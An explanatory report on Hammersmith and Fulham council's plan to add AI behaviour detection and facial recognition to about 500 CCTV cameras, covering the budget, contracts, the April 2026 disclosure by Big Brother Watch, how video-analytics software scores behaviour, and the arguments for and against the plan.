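# Hammersmith and Fulham's plan for AI surveillance on 500 CCTV cameras

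## What the council approved and what Big Brother Watch revealed

The council of Hammersmith and Fulham, a borough in west London, claims to have more public cameras per head than anywhere else in the United Kingdom. In September 2025 its cabinet, the small group of councillors who make its main decisions, approved £3.2 million to extend the network over three years. Just under half the money was for artificial intelligence (AI), including software to analyse footage from about 500 existing cameras. The plan also included 20 new cameras that would recognise faces in the street. In April 2026 Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against state surveillance, said it had obtained documents about the project. According to the group, the plans also covered detecting falls and "aggressive" behaviour, neither of which appeared in the report that the cabinet approved.

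Closed-circuit television (CCTV) means cameras whose pictures go to a control room and a recording store, not to the public. Video analytics is software that analyses camera footage automatically, live or after the event. Behaviour detection is video analytics that flags what people appear to be doing, such as fighting, falling or loitering, without needing to identify them. Facial recognition is used to identify people. Live facial recognition (LFR) compares people's faces with a watchlist, a set of face images, as they pass the camera. Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches stored footage for a given face after an event. Both kinds have been in the council's plan since September 2025. Behaviour detection became a public issue only when the documents came out.

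### The borough's cameras and control room

Operators in the council's control room watch live feeds day and night for crime and anti-social behaviour. The latter is the official British term for conduct that causes harassment, alarm, distress or nuisance, some of which is not criminal. Operators can pass pictures straight to the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, or to the Law Enforcement Team, the council's own uniformed patrol. The council also earns money by monitoring cameras for other boroughs, including 100 in Westminster.

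Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *New CCTV technology to help Met Police fight crime* (2025), the press release for the plan, says the network contributed to 754 arrests in 2024. The council's *Crime falls as H&F invests in keeping people safe* (2025), published seven months earlier, puts the number for the same year at 757. The difference is trivial, but the official figures for this network are often inconsistent.

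Published counts of the borough's cameras differ. Highways News' *First phase of new multi-sensor camera technology delivered*, an early account of the modernisation, put the network at 1,869. In July 2024 the council told councillors that the total had risen from about 1,800 to over 2,000, on the streets and across its housing estates. In February 2025 it called the network "2,000-strong". The September 2025 press release gave "more than 2,500", while journalists who covered the cabinet meeting that week reported more than 2,000. Those last two figures are compatible, and part of the gap may come from how cameras are counted, though this is a guess. SecurityInformed (2025) reported that the installation company North had put up 60 multi-directional cameras in the borough, and a unit with several lenses could count as one camera or several. With a population of just over 180,000, the borough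 has a camera for about every 70 to 90 residents, and the AI upgrade would reach between a fifth and a quarter of the network.

Reports also differ on the cost of the earlier modernisation. The council put it at £5.4 million in 2024 and again in its September 2025 press release. Press coverage of the September 2025 cabinet report gave £4.5 million, and Highways News gave a round £5 million. Someone may have swapped the digits in £5.4 million and £4.5 million. The larger figure is better supported, because the council used it twice, more than a year apart.

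That money bought a single camera system, which the trade journalist Mark Rowe describes in *West London public space CCTV*. The council merged three separate and costly systems into Security Center, a product from the software company Genetec, which North installed. Almost all the borough's cameras now run through it, and the same number of operators can monitor more of them. The council chose Genetec partly because the product could take in analytics and support AI-driven monitoring, so the infrastructure for AI was largely in place by the time councillors voted on it. Some analytics had come even earlier. The first multi-sensor cameras, at the White City Estate and Shepherds Bush Green, were to supply data as well as pictures, though the proposed uses were rerouting traffic and managing air quality.

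### The assurance of 2024

In July 2024 council officers reported on the modernisation to the Social Inclusion and Community Safety Policy and Accountability Committee, a scrutiny panel of councillors. The programme was then at its midpoint, with £1.9 million of the £5.4 million spent. Neil Thurlow, the director responsible for the report, told the committee that the network would get AI but not facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Hammersmith and Fulham builds on largest CCTV network per person in UK* reported the exclusion of facial recognition in its sub-headline. It also quoted Thurlow's promise that the council would test AI against the "highest ethics" and would not use it "for spyware or anything like that at all".

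Reports differ on how firm this assurance was. Biometric Update wrote that Thurlow had "clearly specified" that the investment did not include facial recognition, while the local reporter Ben Lynch later wrote that Thurlow had "suggested" this. Either way, Thurlow was an officer describing the programme to a scrutiny committee, which does not bind a later cabinet as a formal resolution might. Still, residents who followed the matter in 2024 would have believed that the cameras would not recognise faces. The assurance lasted about fourteen months, until a September 2025 decision overturned it. The council's notice for that decision lists Thurlow as the contact officer.

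### The cabinet decision of 15 September 2025

The official record, Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *CCTV and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the outcome of the paper that went to the cabinet as "Recommendations Approved". In the fullest press account, FulhamSW6's *AI Powered Surveillance to Be Introduced Across the Borough* (2025), Lynch pointed out that the decision reversed the 2024 position on facial recognition.

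Council officers proposed two LFR cameras at each of ten places they had identified as crime hotspots. The sites include Uxbridge Road outside Shepherd's Bush Market, Wood Lane outside the Westfield shopping centre, and King Street. The cameras would compare faces with a police database in real time, and control-room staff would verify each match before the police acted on it. But the officers wrote that this part of the plan was "heavily contingent on police support". They reported that early conversations with the police had gone well, and the Metropolitan Police was still assessing its own trial of fixed LFR cameras in Croydon, south London.

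That condition applied to the live cameras. The plan included RFR separately, as one of the functions of the AI upgrade. Officers introduced it with the word "importantly" and said it would let the control room search footage from across the network and trace a suspect's route. Someone who heard only that the live cameras were waiting on the police could easily miss that the council also planned a second form of facial recognition.

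For the 500 cameras the cabinet report has a fairly specific list of functions:

- quicker playback and automatic searching of recorded footage;
- automatic tracking of vehicles;
- tracking of suspects across the borough, with the help of RFR;
- alerts about crowds;
- recognition of knives.

Officers added a catch-all, "other tools that will make more effective use of the camera system". The list does not include behaviour detection. A crowd alert comes closest, but it detects that many people have gathered without judging how they are behaving, and knife recognition only identifies an object. The catch-all could cover almost anything a supplier might offer, but a councillor who read it in September 2025 would have had no particular reason to think of software to detect aggression.

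Big Brother Watch objected at once, initially to facial recognition, which it called "an unprecedented level of mass surveillance" in BBC News' *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV*. Its legal and policy officer, Jasleen Chaggar, also complained that the council wanted to review people's "movements and behaviours after the fact", a reference to searching recordings.

### Where the £3.2 million goes

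The cabinet report puts the total at £3.203 million, to be spent between the financial years 2025/26 and 2027/28. Its budget includes £1.5 million for "AI cameras". The council's press release gives a round figure of £1 million for cameras in parks, where reports of assaults and anti-social behaviour had risen. That leaves about £0.7 million for everything else.

| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
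| "AI cameras": includes the upgrade of about 500 existing cameras; the 20 LFR cameras have no line of their own | £1.5 million |
| CCTV in parks | about £1 million |
| The remainder, by subtraction. Other items in the plan include speakers on 50 cameras, spotlights on another 50, and drones | about £0.7 million |
| Total | £3.203 million |

The budget does not separate the 20 LFR cameras from the upgrade of the 500, so the upgrade would cost at most £1.5 million. Spread over 500 cameras, a provisional number, that is at most £3,000 each. This is modest for street surveillance because the council would keep its existing cameras and connect them to analytics servers, computers that receive the pictures and run the software on them. Passers-by could therefore not tell which cameras had been upgraded.

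The money comes from developer contributions, which builders pay to a council in connection with planning permission, and from fees other boroughs pay for CCTV services.

### Two contracts, one of them still obscure

The cabinet voted on the budget, and a senior council officer, the Executive Director of Place, then handled the purchasing in two parts.

On 10 December 2025 the Executive Director approved a contract for physical equipment. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Procurement Strategy and Contract Award Report for Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV)* (2025) lists cameras with speakers and lights, deployable cameras, more storage for footage, and additional cameras for King Street and the Thames Path. The council bought through a national framework, a list of approved suppliers from which public bodies can order without running a full tender. It treated the purchase as urgent and put the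 supplier's name and the price in appendices withheld as commercially confidential. Councillors had until 15 December to call in the decision, which means demanding a review before it took effect, and the official record lists no call-ins.

None of this covered the AI upgrade, which appeared in the notice of a further decision, Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Direct award for enhanced CCTV technology* (2025), on 16 December, the day the equipment decision was to take effect. A direct award is a contract that a public body gives to a supplier it chooses without competition. The stated aim was to enhance the borough's video systems "to include AI assisted operations", and the Executive Director was to decide in January 2026.

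The notice has the status "For Determination" and names no supplier or price. It places the decision in a band for capital spending of up to £1.5 million, the same figure as the "AI cameras" line in the budget. This may be a coincidence, because the wording looks like one of the council's standard categories for large decisions. North and Genetec are the obvious candidates for the work, since North installed the present system and Genetec wrote its software. It is unclear whether the Executive Director made the award.

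The gap matters more than a missing invoice usually would because the cabinet had approved only a budget, a list of functions and a catch-all. The council had delegated the purchase to an officer, so that officer, and later whoever configured the product, would decide exactly what the software looked for. If behaviour detection joined the plan after September 2025, it most likely did so at this stage.

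### The disclosure of April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Big Brother Watch published *Council plans to wire AI surveillance into 500 CCTV cameras*, a short post that pointed readers to an article in the *Telegraph*. The group wrote that it had obtained documents showing that the plans covered "slip and fall detection", "vehicle ID and tracking" and "'aggressive' behaviour". Its head of research and investigations said that using AI to detect "aggression" or "suspicious behaviour" would lead the system to flag ordinary conduct. The *Telegraph*'s headline described a Labour council using AI-enabled CCTV to spot "suspicious behaviour".

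Set beside what the council had already published, the new matter is narrower than the headline suggests.

| Function | Cabinet report, September 2025 | Council's press release, September 2025 | Big Brother Watch, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded footage | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Tracking vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking suspects | Yes, with RFR | Yes | Not mentioned |
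| Alerts about crowds | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Recognising knives or other weapons | Yes, knives | Yes, weapons | Not mentioned |
| Detecting falls | No | No | Yes |
| Detecting "aggressive" behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| Detecting "suspicious" behaviour | No | No | In the group's comment and the *Telegraph* headline, but not in its list of what the plans include |

Vehicle tracking had been public for seven months, but the detection of falls and aggression was new. The last row, "suspicious behaviour", made the headline but has the thinnest evidence. The phrase does not appear in Big Brother Watch's own summary of the documents or in its 6 May post, *London Council goes FULL ORWELL* (2026), which repeats the same three functions. The documents may well contain the phrase, but what the group has published better supports the claim about aggression. The two claims are not interchangeable,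 because a punch is at least a visible event, whereas almost anything can look suspicious to somebody.

The posts also overstate the cost. In April, Big Brother Watch wrote that the council was spending £3 million to put AI into 500 cameras. That figure is the budget for the whole programme, including parks and loudspeakers, and AI accounts for at most half of it. The May post also carried a hashtag against facial recognition, although none of the three functions it listed involves recognising a face. Posts like these make it harder for residents to tell which technology the argument is about.

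A larger difficulty is that neither post reproduces the documents or says what kind they are. Neither includes a reply from the council. If the source is a specification that the council wrote for its supplier, then the council asked for aggression detection and presumably intends to use it. If it is a supplier's product description, the function may be listed only because it is a standard feature. The second explanation is plausible. In *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), a Liberty Investigates investigation with *The Times*, Sarah Wilson and Matt Dathan reported that manufacturers market AI cameras as able to detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and that buyers choose which functions to switch on. Some councils own cameras with built-in facial recognition and have never activated it.

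Genetec's announcement about the borough's new system, which is evidence from outside the campaign, suggests that the council's interest was real. It was already online in March 2026, before the disclosure. Rowe reported it, and Security On Screen's *Hammersmith & Fulham transforms borough-wide safety and efficiency with Genetec* also carried it. The announcement ends by saying that "real-time object detection, behaviour analysis and pattern recognition" were all "being explored" for the council's next phase. Vendors like to hint at the next sale, so their publicity is a weak guide to what a customer will buy, and exploring these features does not mean the council had ordered them. But the announcement quotes Thurlow by name, so the council's staff had at least some part in it, and Genetec had no reason to make its customer look sinister.

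Together, the two sources make it likely that behaviour detection was under consideration for the borough's cameras by early 2026. They do not show whether the council required it, took it as an option or only saw it on a list. There is also no evidence that the software has yet alerted an operator to look at a picture from any of the borough's cameras because somebody seemed aggressive.

### Elections, and the position since

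Big Brother Watch published its second post the day before the borough's election on 7 May 2026. Labour, which has run the council since 2014, won 38 of the 50 seats, and the Conservatives won the other 12. According to FulhamSW6's *Some Old Faces and New in Hammersmith & Fulham Cabinet* (2026), Labour had one more seat than just before the vote. The party and the leader who approved the camera plan are therefore still in charge of it, but many issues affect a local election, so the result is poor evidence of what residents think about video analytics.

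That leader is Stephen Cowan, who told the cabinet in September 2025 that the council was "pioneering the use of artificial intelligence" to identify offenders. Rebecca Harvey had been Cabinet Member for Social Inclusion and Community Safety, the post whose holder the Executive Director was to consult on the December equipment contract. That post no longer exists. Lisa Homan is now cabinet member for Community Safety and has presumably taken over the camera programme.

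In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police, on whom the council's LFR cameras depended, announced the outcome of the Croydon trial that the borough's officers had been waiting for. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people walked past the cameras in six months and that police made 173 arrests. The force planned to install fixed LFR cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and presented this expansion as following from its victory in an April court case over its use of LFR. These developments removed some of the reasons for delay in Hammersmith and Fulham. But the force named sites in central London, and its general enthusiasm for LFR does not commit it to supporting the council's 20 cameras.

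Other councils have gone further with little publicity. Wilson and Dathan found facial recognition enabled on 193 cameras in North Tyneside and 130 in Preston, though Preston said only one of its cameras, inside a council building, had a watchlist. When they asked Hammersmith and Fulham in August 2026, nearly a year after the cabinet vote, the council replied that its LFR cameras were not yet operational and that it had not scrapped the project. Liberty Investigates published that answer on 29 August, and no later statement from the council has been found.

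The answer covered only the 20 LFR cameras, so it doesn't show whether the 500 existing cameras have been connected to analytics servers. That work falls under a separate contract and may not have to wait for the police. The software could be running already, or the council could still be choosing it.

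## How software detects behaviour in camera footage

Software from different makers mostly follows the same steps to raise alerts about behaviour. It finds people in the picture, follows them from one moment to the next, scores their behaviour, and alerts an operator if the score is high enough. Products differ most in how they calculate the score. The council has not published the name of the product it wants for the 500 cameras. Benchmark Magazine names Hanwha Vision, a South Korean manufacturer, as the maker of AI-powered cameras in the borough's upgrade, and Genetec supplies the control-room system. Knowing these suppliers is not enough to tell how the software would recognise aggression.

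### From the camera to the operator

Suppose two men argue at a bus stop and one shoves the other to the ground. The camera captures this as a series of still pictures, or frames. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, tested behaviour detection at Willesden Green station in north-west London from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, puts the expected flow from 24 cameras at about 330,000 frames every ten minutes. At the trial's rate of 25 frames a second per camera, 500 cameras would produce 12,500 frames every second.

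To save computing power, software often analyses only a sample of a video's frames. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) took one frame every two seconds from videos shorter than a minute, and 32 frames in total from longer ones. A shove can begin and end between two sampled frames, and they acknowledge that their sampling can miss brief events.

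Next, a detector searches each frame for people and objects. It records a rectangle around each one, a class such as "human", and the likelihood that the class is right. ONVIF's *Analytics Service Spec* is an industry standard for passing these records between cameras and control-room software. It includes a sample record of a person with a likelihood of 0.8. The format also has fields for clothing, bags and what the person is doing.

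Tracking then links the rectangles from frame to frame by position, speed and appearance, so the man who shoves keeps one identity number throughout the clip. It can go wrong when people pass behind things. If the man walks behind the bus shelter and comes out with a new number, the software treats him as a new arrival and restarts any timer.

Many systems also estimate body pose by locating the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees and representing each person as a moving stick figure. A shove appears as two arms straightening towards another figure, and a fall appears as hips dropping fast. This method needs a reasonably large and clear view of the body, which a street camera does not always have. Other systems analyse the images directly.

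The software uses these measurements to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, for whatever behaviour it is meant to detect. If the score passes a threshold, the operator sees an alert with a picture or a short clip and decides what to do. At Willesden Green, supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid.

Feedback on alerts can lead to changes in the software. TfL's system flagged people who followed someone else through a ticket gate without paying, but many of them were children with their parents. The project team marked these alerts as invalid and set the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

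### What moving the threshold does

In a hypothetical test of 100 clips, ten show a real fight. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real incident.

| Threshold | Fights that raise an alert | Fights missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raises sensitivity, the share of real fights that trigger an alert, from 40% to 90%, but produces 18 times as many false alerts. Better software improves the results at every threshold, but someone still has to choose between missing more fights and getting more false alerts. Fights are also far rarer on a real street than in this test, which lowers precision, the share of alerts that are real, at every threshold.

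Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold. They try every possible one, plot the share of incidents caught against the share of ordinary clips flagged by mistake, and report the area under the resulting curve. This is a fair way to compare two programs, but a control room has to use one threshold. Borodin and colleagues also reported results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is a convention and is not based on how many false alerts an operator can handle. Unless somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes, a score of 0.8 means only that the clip ranks above one with 0.7, not that eight in ten such clips show a fight.

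### Rules and labelled examples

The simplest way to produce a score is a fixed rule. For loitering, the software times how long a tracked person stays in a zone and raises an alert when they exceed a limit. In a loitering program from the Swedish camera manufacturer Axis, the user draws the zone on the picture as a shape with up to ten corners. The default zone is the whole picture, and a person only partly inside the zone still counts. Axis' *Solution overview* describes a similar "time in area" rule, which can start a recording when somebody stays too long.

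At Willesden Green station, the limit for loitering was ten minutes on a bench or in areas that mattered for suicide prevention, and fifteen minutes in the ticket hall. TfL based some of its time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. Anyone can read and challenge a rule like this, but it can't distinguish someone waiting for a friend from someone waiting for a victim if both stand in the same spot for the same length of time.

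A classifier learns from examples. Developers collect clips, label each one "fight" or "no fight", and run them through a neural network that outputs a score for each. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. If training succeeds, the network also gives sensible scores to clips it was not trained on.

To create training examples, TfL staff spent many days acting out behaviour in front of the station's cameras, and a police firearms officer posed with a machete and a handgun outside opening hours. Acted examples work well enough for falls and weapons. TfL dropped its original plan for detecting aggression, partly because of the training data it would have needed, and had the software detect raised arms instead.

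### Flagging the unusual

Anomaly detectors learn what is usual on a street and flag departures from it. This helps because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. In one version, a neural network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary footage. It then rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the size of the error is used to score how unusual a scene is.

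Unusual behaviour is often harmless. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) described an early set of test videos in which skaters, cyclists and a wheelchair on a walkway counted as anomalies. They argued that nobody can define normal behaviour completely, and that the same act can be normal in one setting and abnormal in another. They therefore trained their detector on videos of accidents and crimes as well as ordinary ones.

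Sultani and colleagues gathered 1,900 surveillance videos, 128 hours in all. Half of them contained one of 13 kinds of event, such as fighting, robbery or a road accident. Because marking exactly when each incident begins and ends takes a great deal of work, they gave each training video a single label, "anomalous" if an event happened anywhere in it and "normal" if not. The network had to learn to locate the event within the video.

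They cut each video into 32 segments. In multiple-instance learning, the general technique they used, the video is a "bag" and its segments are "instances". The network gives each segment a score from 0 to 1. At least one segment in an anomalous bag contains the event, although nobody has marked which, and no segment in a normal bag does. The method therefore compares only the highest-scoring segment of each bag. For every pair of one anomalous and one normal video, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

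**loss = max(0, 1 − A + N) + λ₁ × Σ(sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁)² + λ₂ × Σsᵢ**

Here A is the highest score in the anomalous video and N is the highest in the normal one. If A is 0.8 and N is 0.3, the first term is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. It reaches zero only when A is 1 and N is 0, so training raises A and lowers N. Lowering N reduces the score of the ordinary scene that looks most like an incident, which is the most likely source of a false alert.

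The other two terms use the scores of all the segments in the anomalous video, s₁ to s₃₂. One is the sum of squared differences between the scores of neighbouring segments, which is small when the score changes gradually. The other is the sum of the scores, which is small when only a few segments score high. *A MIL Approach for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2023), which extends the method to several camera views, explains that this second term is used because an incident usually takes up only a short part of a video. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.00008, so these terms have only a small effect on the result. The full training objective also includes a penalty on the size of the network's own weights, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training videos.

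Sultani and colleagues also reported some of their detector's failures. It missed a burglary because the scene was dark, and raised false alarms when insects flew in front of the camera and when people suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race. The training set may also have made the task look easier than it is, because they discarded videos in which the anomaly was unclear. That is a sensible way to build a clean collection, but it removes the ambiguous scenes on which an operator would most want help.

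Later researchers used the same videos but changed most of the method. Borodin and colleagues describe methods that compare several top-scoring segments instead of one, and others that use transformers, which are networks that can relate distant moments in a video. They note that standard ranking methods still tend to rely on conspicuous patterns and background cues, which causes false alarms. Newer work often uses language models. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, covers the field from deep neural networks to language models that also accept images. Products on sale may still use any of these methods, or several together.

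### Describing the behaviour in words

A vision-language model learns to link pictures with text by training on very large numbers of images paired with text. *Event Stream based Multi-Modal Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) credits this training with letting such models generalise across recognition tasks. This appeals to users because a typed description can replace thousands of labelled clips. *TD-VAD* (2026) goes further and trains a detector entirely on written descriptions of events, then applies it to real footage.

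*MoG-VLM* (2026) describes a typical system, which writes a caption for a frame and uses a language model to turn the caption into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. A detail missing from the caption cannot affect the score. Because the process is slow, the system samples more frames where there is movement and concentrates on the footage around frames that have already scored high. The instructions to the language model list "suspicious behaviors" alongside violence and accidents.

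In this method, the wording of the instruction defines what the software should flag, whereas other methods use a time limit or a set of labelled clips. Borodin and colleagues tested six fairly small models with four styles of instruction. The shortest was to answer 1 if a video showed "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and 0 if it did not. Another included the line "Apply your own knowledge of what constitutes deviant behavior." A longer one listed six categories, including fighting and shooting, and added examples.

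With the shortest instruction, a model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 87% of the anomalous clips and raised a few false alerts. When the instruction included the list and the examples, the same model flagged 30% and raised no false alerts. Borodin and colleagues think long instructions overwhelm small models, but that is probably only part of the explanation. More than a third of the anomalous clips in the test showed events that were not on the list, such as burglary and shoplifting, and a model that followed the list exactly should have ignored them.

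Extra training on surveillance clips made the smallest models much less sensitive to how instructions were worded, and larger models may well cope better with long instructions. But whoever writes the instruction still decides which behaviour the software looks for. A supplier or council officer could change what hundreds of cameras flag by editing one sentence, without anyone on the street noticing.

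### From falls to suspicion

The functions that Big Brother Watch disclosed differ a great deal in how easily anyone can define them.

A fall has a fairly clear physical form. An upright body drops quickly and ends up low and roughly horizontal. Software can measure this from the stick figure or the shape of the rectangle, without judging the person's intentions. In TfL's demonstration, a green box surrounded a member of staff walking down some stairs, then turned red when the person reached the floor.

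TfL's "person on floor" alert also picked up rough sleepers, beggars and people sitting with their legs over the platform edge. How fast a person goes down helps to distinguish a collapse from lying down to sleep, but the two can look alike if the camera missed that moment.

Identifying a vehicle is a different kind of task because there is a right answer. Software reads the number plate and records how likely the reading is to be correct. The sample record in ONVIF's standard gives the plate number a likelihood of 0.9 and the country 0.7. When several cameras read the same plate, the locations and times of the readings show the vehicle's route. One misread character can assign the route to the wrong car, but an operator can check the reading against the picture. A plate reading does not identify the driver.

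Aggression is harder to detect. Punches and kicks are visible, but similar movements occur in a boxing lesson or a boisterous greeting. Sultani and colleagues call anomalous behaviour "quite subjective", and Borodin and colleagues define it relative to a particular place and time. Much aggression also involves little movement. A man can threaten someone quietly with his hands in his pockets, and a camera without a microphone would record two people talking.

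TfL tried to detect aggression by looking for raised arms, which PoliticsHome's *Test tube* describes as a "clever workaround" that sometimes produced false alerts. TfL reasoned that people often raise their arms in violent situations, for example to surrender, and that threatened staff could use the gesture to call for help if they could not reach their radios. An alert for "aggression" could therefore be triggered by the victim. It would still be useful, since an operator would want to see the scene in either case, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who had done something wrong.

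"Suspicious" is harder still, because it describes what an observer thinks somebody may be about to do. Wandsworth Council gives an example from a late-night camera patrol around Tooting Broadway in south London. An operator noticed two "suspicious" men who seemed to be working together to pick out victims, and one of them then approached a passer-by. The operator was looking for phone thieves in an area where residents had raised concerns, and could watch how the men behaved together. Someone without that knowledge would see only two men standing about at night in much of the footage.

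The word "suspicious" is easier to apply when the offence is known. According to Brent Council's *AI Cameras Catch Offenders Within Hours* (2026), cameras at places where people illegally dump rubbish "activate the moment they detect suspicious movement". Dumping follows a visible pattern in which someone stops, unloads something and leaves. On an ordinary shopping street, "suspicious" could refer to almost any offence, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute for it.

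| Stand-in for "suspicious" | Method | Who else might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in one place too long | A timer and a zone | Someone waiting for a friend or sleeping rough |
| Moving unlike most people there | An anomaly detector | A wheelchair user or a runner |
| Resembling clips that someone labelled suspicious | A classifier | People who look or move like those in the clips |
| Matching the word itself | A vision-language model | Hard to know before testing |

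Big Brother Watch predicted that such software would flag ordinary behaviour. Software meant to detect suspicious behaviour almost certainly would, because most of the behaviour it uses as a stand-in for suspicion is lawful. How often this would happen depends on the stand-in and the threshold for flagging it, and nobody has published either for Hammersmith and Fulham.

### Teenagers outside a station

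Two teenagers are play-fighting outside a Tube station at four in the afternoon while their three friends film them. They grapple, one gets the other in a headlock, and both end up on the ground, unhurt.

A loitering rule with a ten-minute limit may have raised an alert before the play-fight began, and would have done the same if the group had only been talking. A friend cheering might trigger a raised-arms rule. A fight classifier would probably give the clip a high score, because fast-moving limbs and bodies close together are also common in clips of real fights. Developers could correct this by training the classifier on many play-fights labelled as harmless, but they would have to find the clips and make sure the labels were right.

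An anomaly detector trained on footage of this corner might give the scene a low score at the end of the school day and a high one at midnight. With a vision-language model, much would depend on the caption. "Teenagers messing about" and "youths attacking a boy" could both describe the same frame, and a language model that receives only the caption cannot be used to check which is accurate.

If the score is 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 produces no alert. With a threshold of 0.5, an operator gets an alert, plays the clip, sees the others laughing and dismisses it. Under TfL's system, the correct reply would depend on what the alert was supposed to detect. An alert for fighting movements would be valid but need no action, while an alert for aggression would be invalid. A council could therefore reduce its count of false alerts by renaming the function, without changing the software.

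The same pictures could show bullying. The boy in the headlock may be laughing because he is afraid to do anything else. A teacher who knew the group might recognise this, but an operator watching a silent ten-second clip probably would not, especially after dismissing several harmless scuffles that week.

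## The case for the plan and the case against it

Stephen Cowan, the council's leader, and his colleagues have defended the plan mainly as a way to search footage, track suspects and recognise faces. Their announcements contain no argument for software that flags aggression. Big Brother Watch also began with facial recognition and turned to behaviour detection only in April 2026. The two sides have therefore often failed to address each other's arguments, and the case for behaviour detection has to be extrapolated from what the council has said about the other functions.

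### The council's argument

Pieced together from several statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Residents are entitled to feel safe on their own streets, and crime takes that away from them.
2. The police have too few officers to deter or respond to all of it, so the council has to help.
3. The borough has more than 2,000 cameras, and its operators cannot watch them all.
4. Software can direct operators to the pictures that matter, and can search recordings in seconds.
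5. Better evidence helps the courts to convict offenders.
6. Trained staff check what the software finds, so people remain in charge.
7. Developers and other boroughs pay for the upgrade.
8. The council should therefore go ahead.

Cowan defends the plan on safety grounds, saying in Hammersmith & Fulham Council's announcement that "every parent deserves to know their children are safe walking our streets" and that women should feel secure coming home at night. Rebecca Harvey, then the cabinet member for community safety, made a similar case in May 2025, before the AI decision. SecurityInformed reported that Harvey called the modernised cameras part of the council's "proactive steps" to protect women and girls. Both statements rest on a moral claim as well as a prediction about crime. The moral claim is that people who are afraid to walk home have also lost some freedom, and that this loss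 matters at least as much as a passer-by's dislike of being filmed.

The claim about police numbers comes from *Fighting back with AI*, in which Sharon Lea made the council's case to local government readers. Lea wrote that police resources were "badly stretched" across London and that the council had "stepped in". The council can fairly say that it pays for people as well as cameras. Its Law Enforcement Team costs £4.85 million a year, and it spends another £1 million on a unit dealing with gangs, violence and exploitation. The AI part of the camera plan costs at most £500,000 a year over three years, about a tenth of the cost of the Law Enforcement Team's patrols.

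Two thousand cameras produce 48,000 hours of footage a day. Even if one person could follow 20 screens at once, the control room would need 100 operators on duty day and night to watch them all. Council officers told the cabinet that the new tools would make operators more efficient and quicker to respond, according to FulhamSW6.

If behaviour detection flags a fight on a screen that nobody is watching, a patrol could get there before it ends. A fall alert could bring help to someone lying unconscious in an empty street. Searching recordings can't provide that immediate help. One resident, Annie, 35, told BBC News that cameras felt like "an after-the-fact issue" and that she would prefer "preventative things". Facial recognition on stored footage doesn't address her complaint, but behaviour detection might, if it works.

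Cowan has said more about evidence than about prevention. He told the cabinet that the criminal justice system was "broken", which he blamed on austerity, and that the courts had great difficulty dealing with cases. He said evidence that "goes above and beyond" would help. The council points to the killing of Albert Alfonso and Paul Longworth in Shepherd's Bush, where its cameras tracked the suspect, and to a fatal shooting in West Kensington, where footage helped to secure convictions. Both cases show the value of cameras, but neither depended on the AI upgrade. The argument for the software has to be that operators would find such footage sooner, or find footage they would otherwise miss.

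Cowan also spoke of international organised crime and of protecting children "at risk of being groomed into crime". Following a suspect's route across the borough could plausibly help with these problems, though an alert about a scuffle probably would not.

The council has promised that operators will verify every facial recognition match before the police act. It has announced no equivalent rule for behaviour alerts, which would be harder to check than a match between two pictures of a face. Neither the announcement nor the later council motion names a body that would review how well operators carry out these checks.

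The council says that developer contributions and fees from other boroughs will cover the plan's cost, while Big Brother Watch calls the funding "taxpayers' money". The plan need not add to residents' council tax, but other boroughs' fees come out of public budgets, and developer contributions become public money once a council receives them. The council might have spent some of those contributions on something else, depending on the terms of each planning agreement.

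### Objections to behaviour detection

Big Brother Watch has said little about behaviour detection in the borough beyond its prediction that the software would flag ordinary conduct. A full case against it borrows from what the group and others say about surveillance in general:

1. Software that looks for "aggression" or "suspicious behaviour" will flag people who are doing nothing wrong.
2. To find the few, it has to analyse everyone who passes, without any reason to suspect them.
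3. People who know this may give up lawful conduct that could attract attention.
4. No specific law governs the practice, and residents have not agreed to it.
5. The council should therefore not switch it on.

The system would certainly produce some false alerts, and the harm would depend on how many there were and how people responded to them. A false alert affects almost no one if an operator glances at the clip and dismisses it, but it does affect a group of teenagers if a uniformed patrol questions them.

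The objection to monitoring people without suspicion would hold even if the software made no errors. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, said in criticising police LFR that people "should not be monitored unless there is suspicion of wrongdoing". CCTV operators have always watched people without suspecting them, as a supporter of the plan could point out, but an operator can attend to only a few screens, so most people on most cameras pass unexamined. Software would remove that limit, which the council presents as the main benefit of the upgrade and someone who holds Garbett's principle would see as the main harm.

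It is harder to judge whether people would change their behaviour. The Local Government Association, the membership body for councils in England and Wales, has warned that surveillance could deter people from demonstrations, public meetings and community events. It was responding to a government consultation on police technology, but the concern applies to any camera operator. People would also have trouble knowing what to avoid, because the council has not published what would trigger a behaviour-detection alert. Some might stop lingering or shouting just in case, while others would carry on as before because they did not know the software existed.

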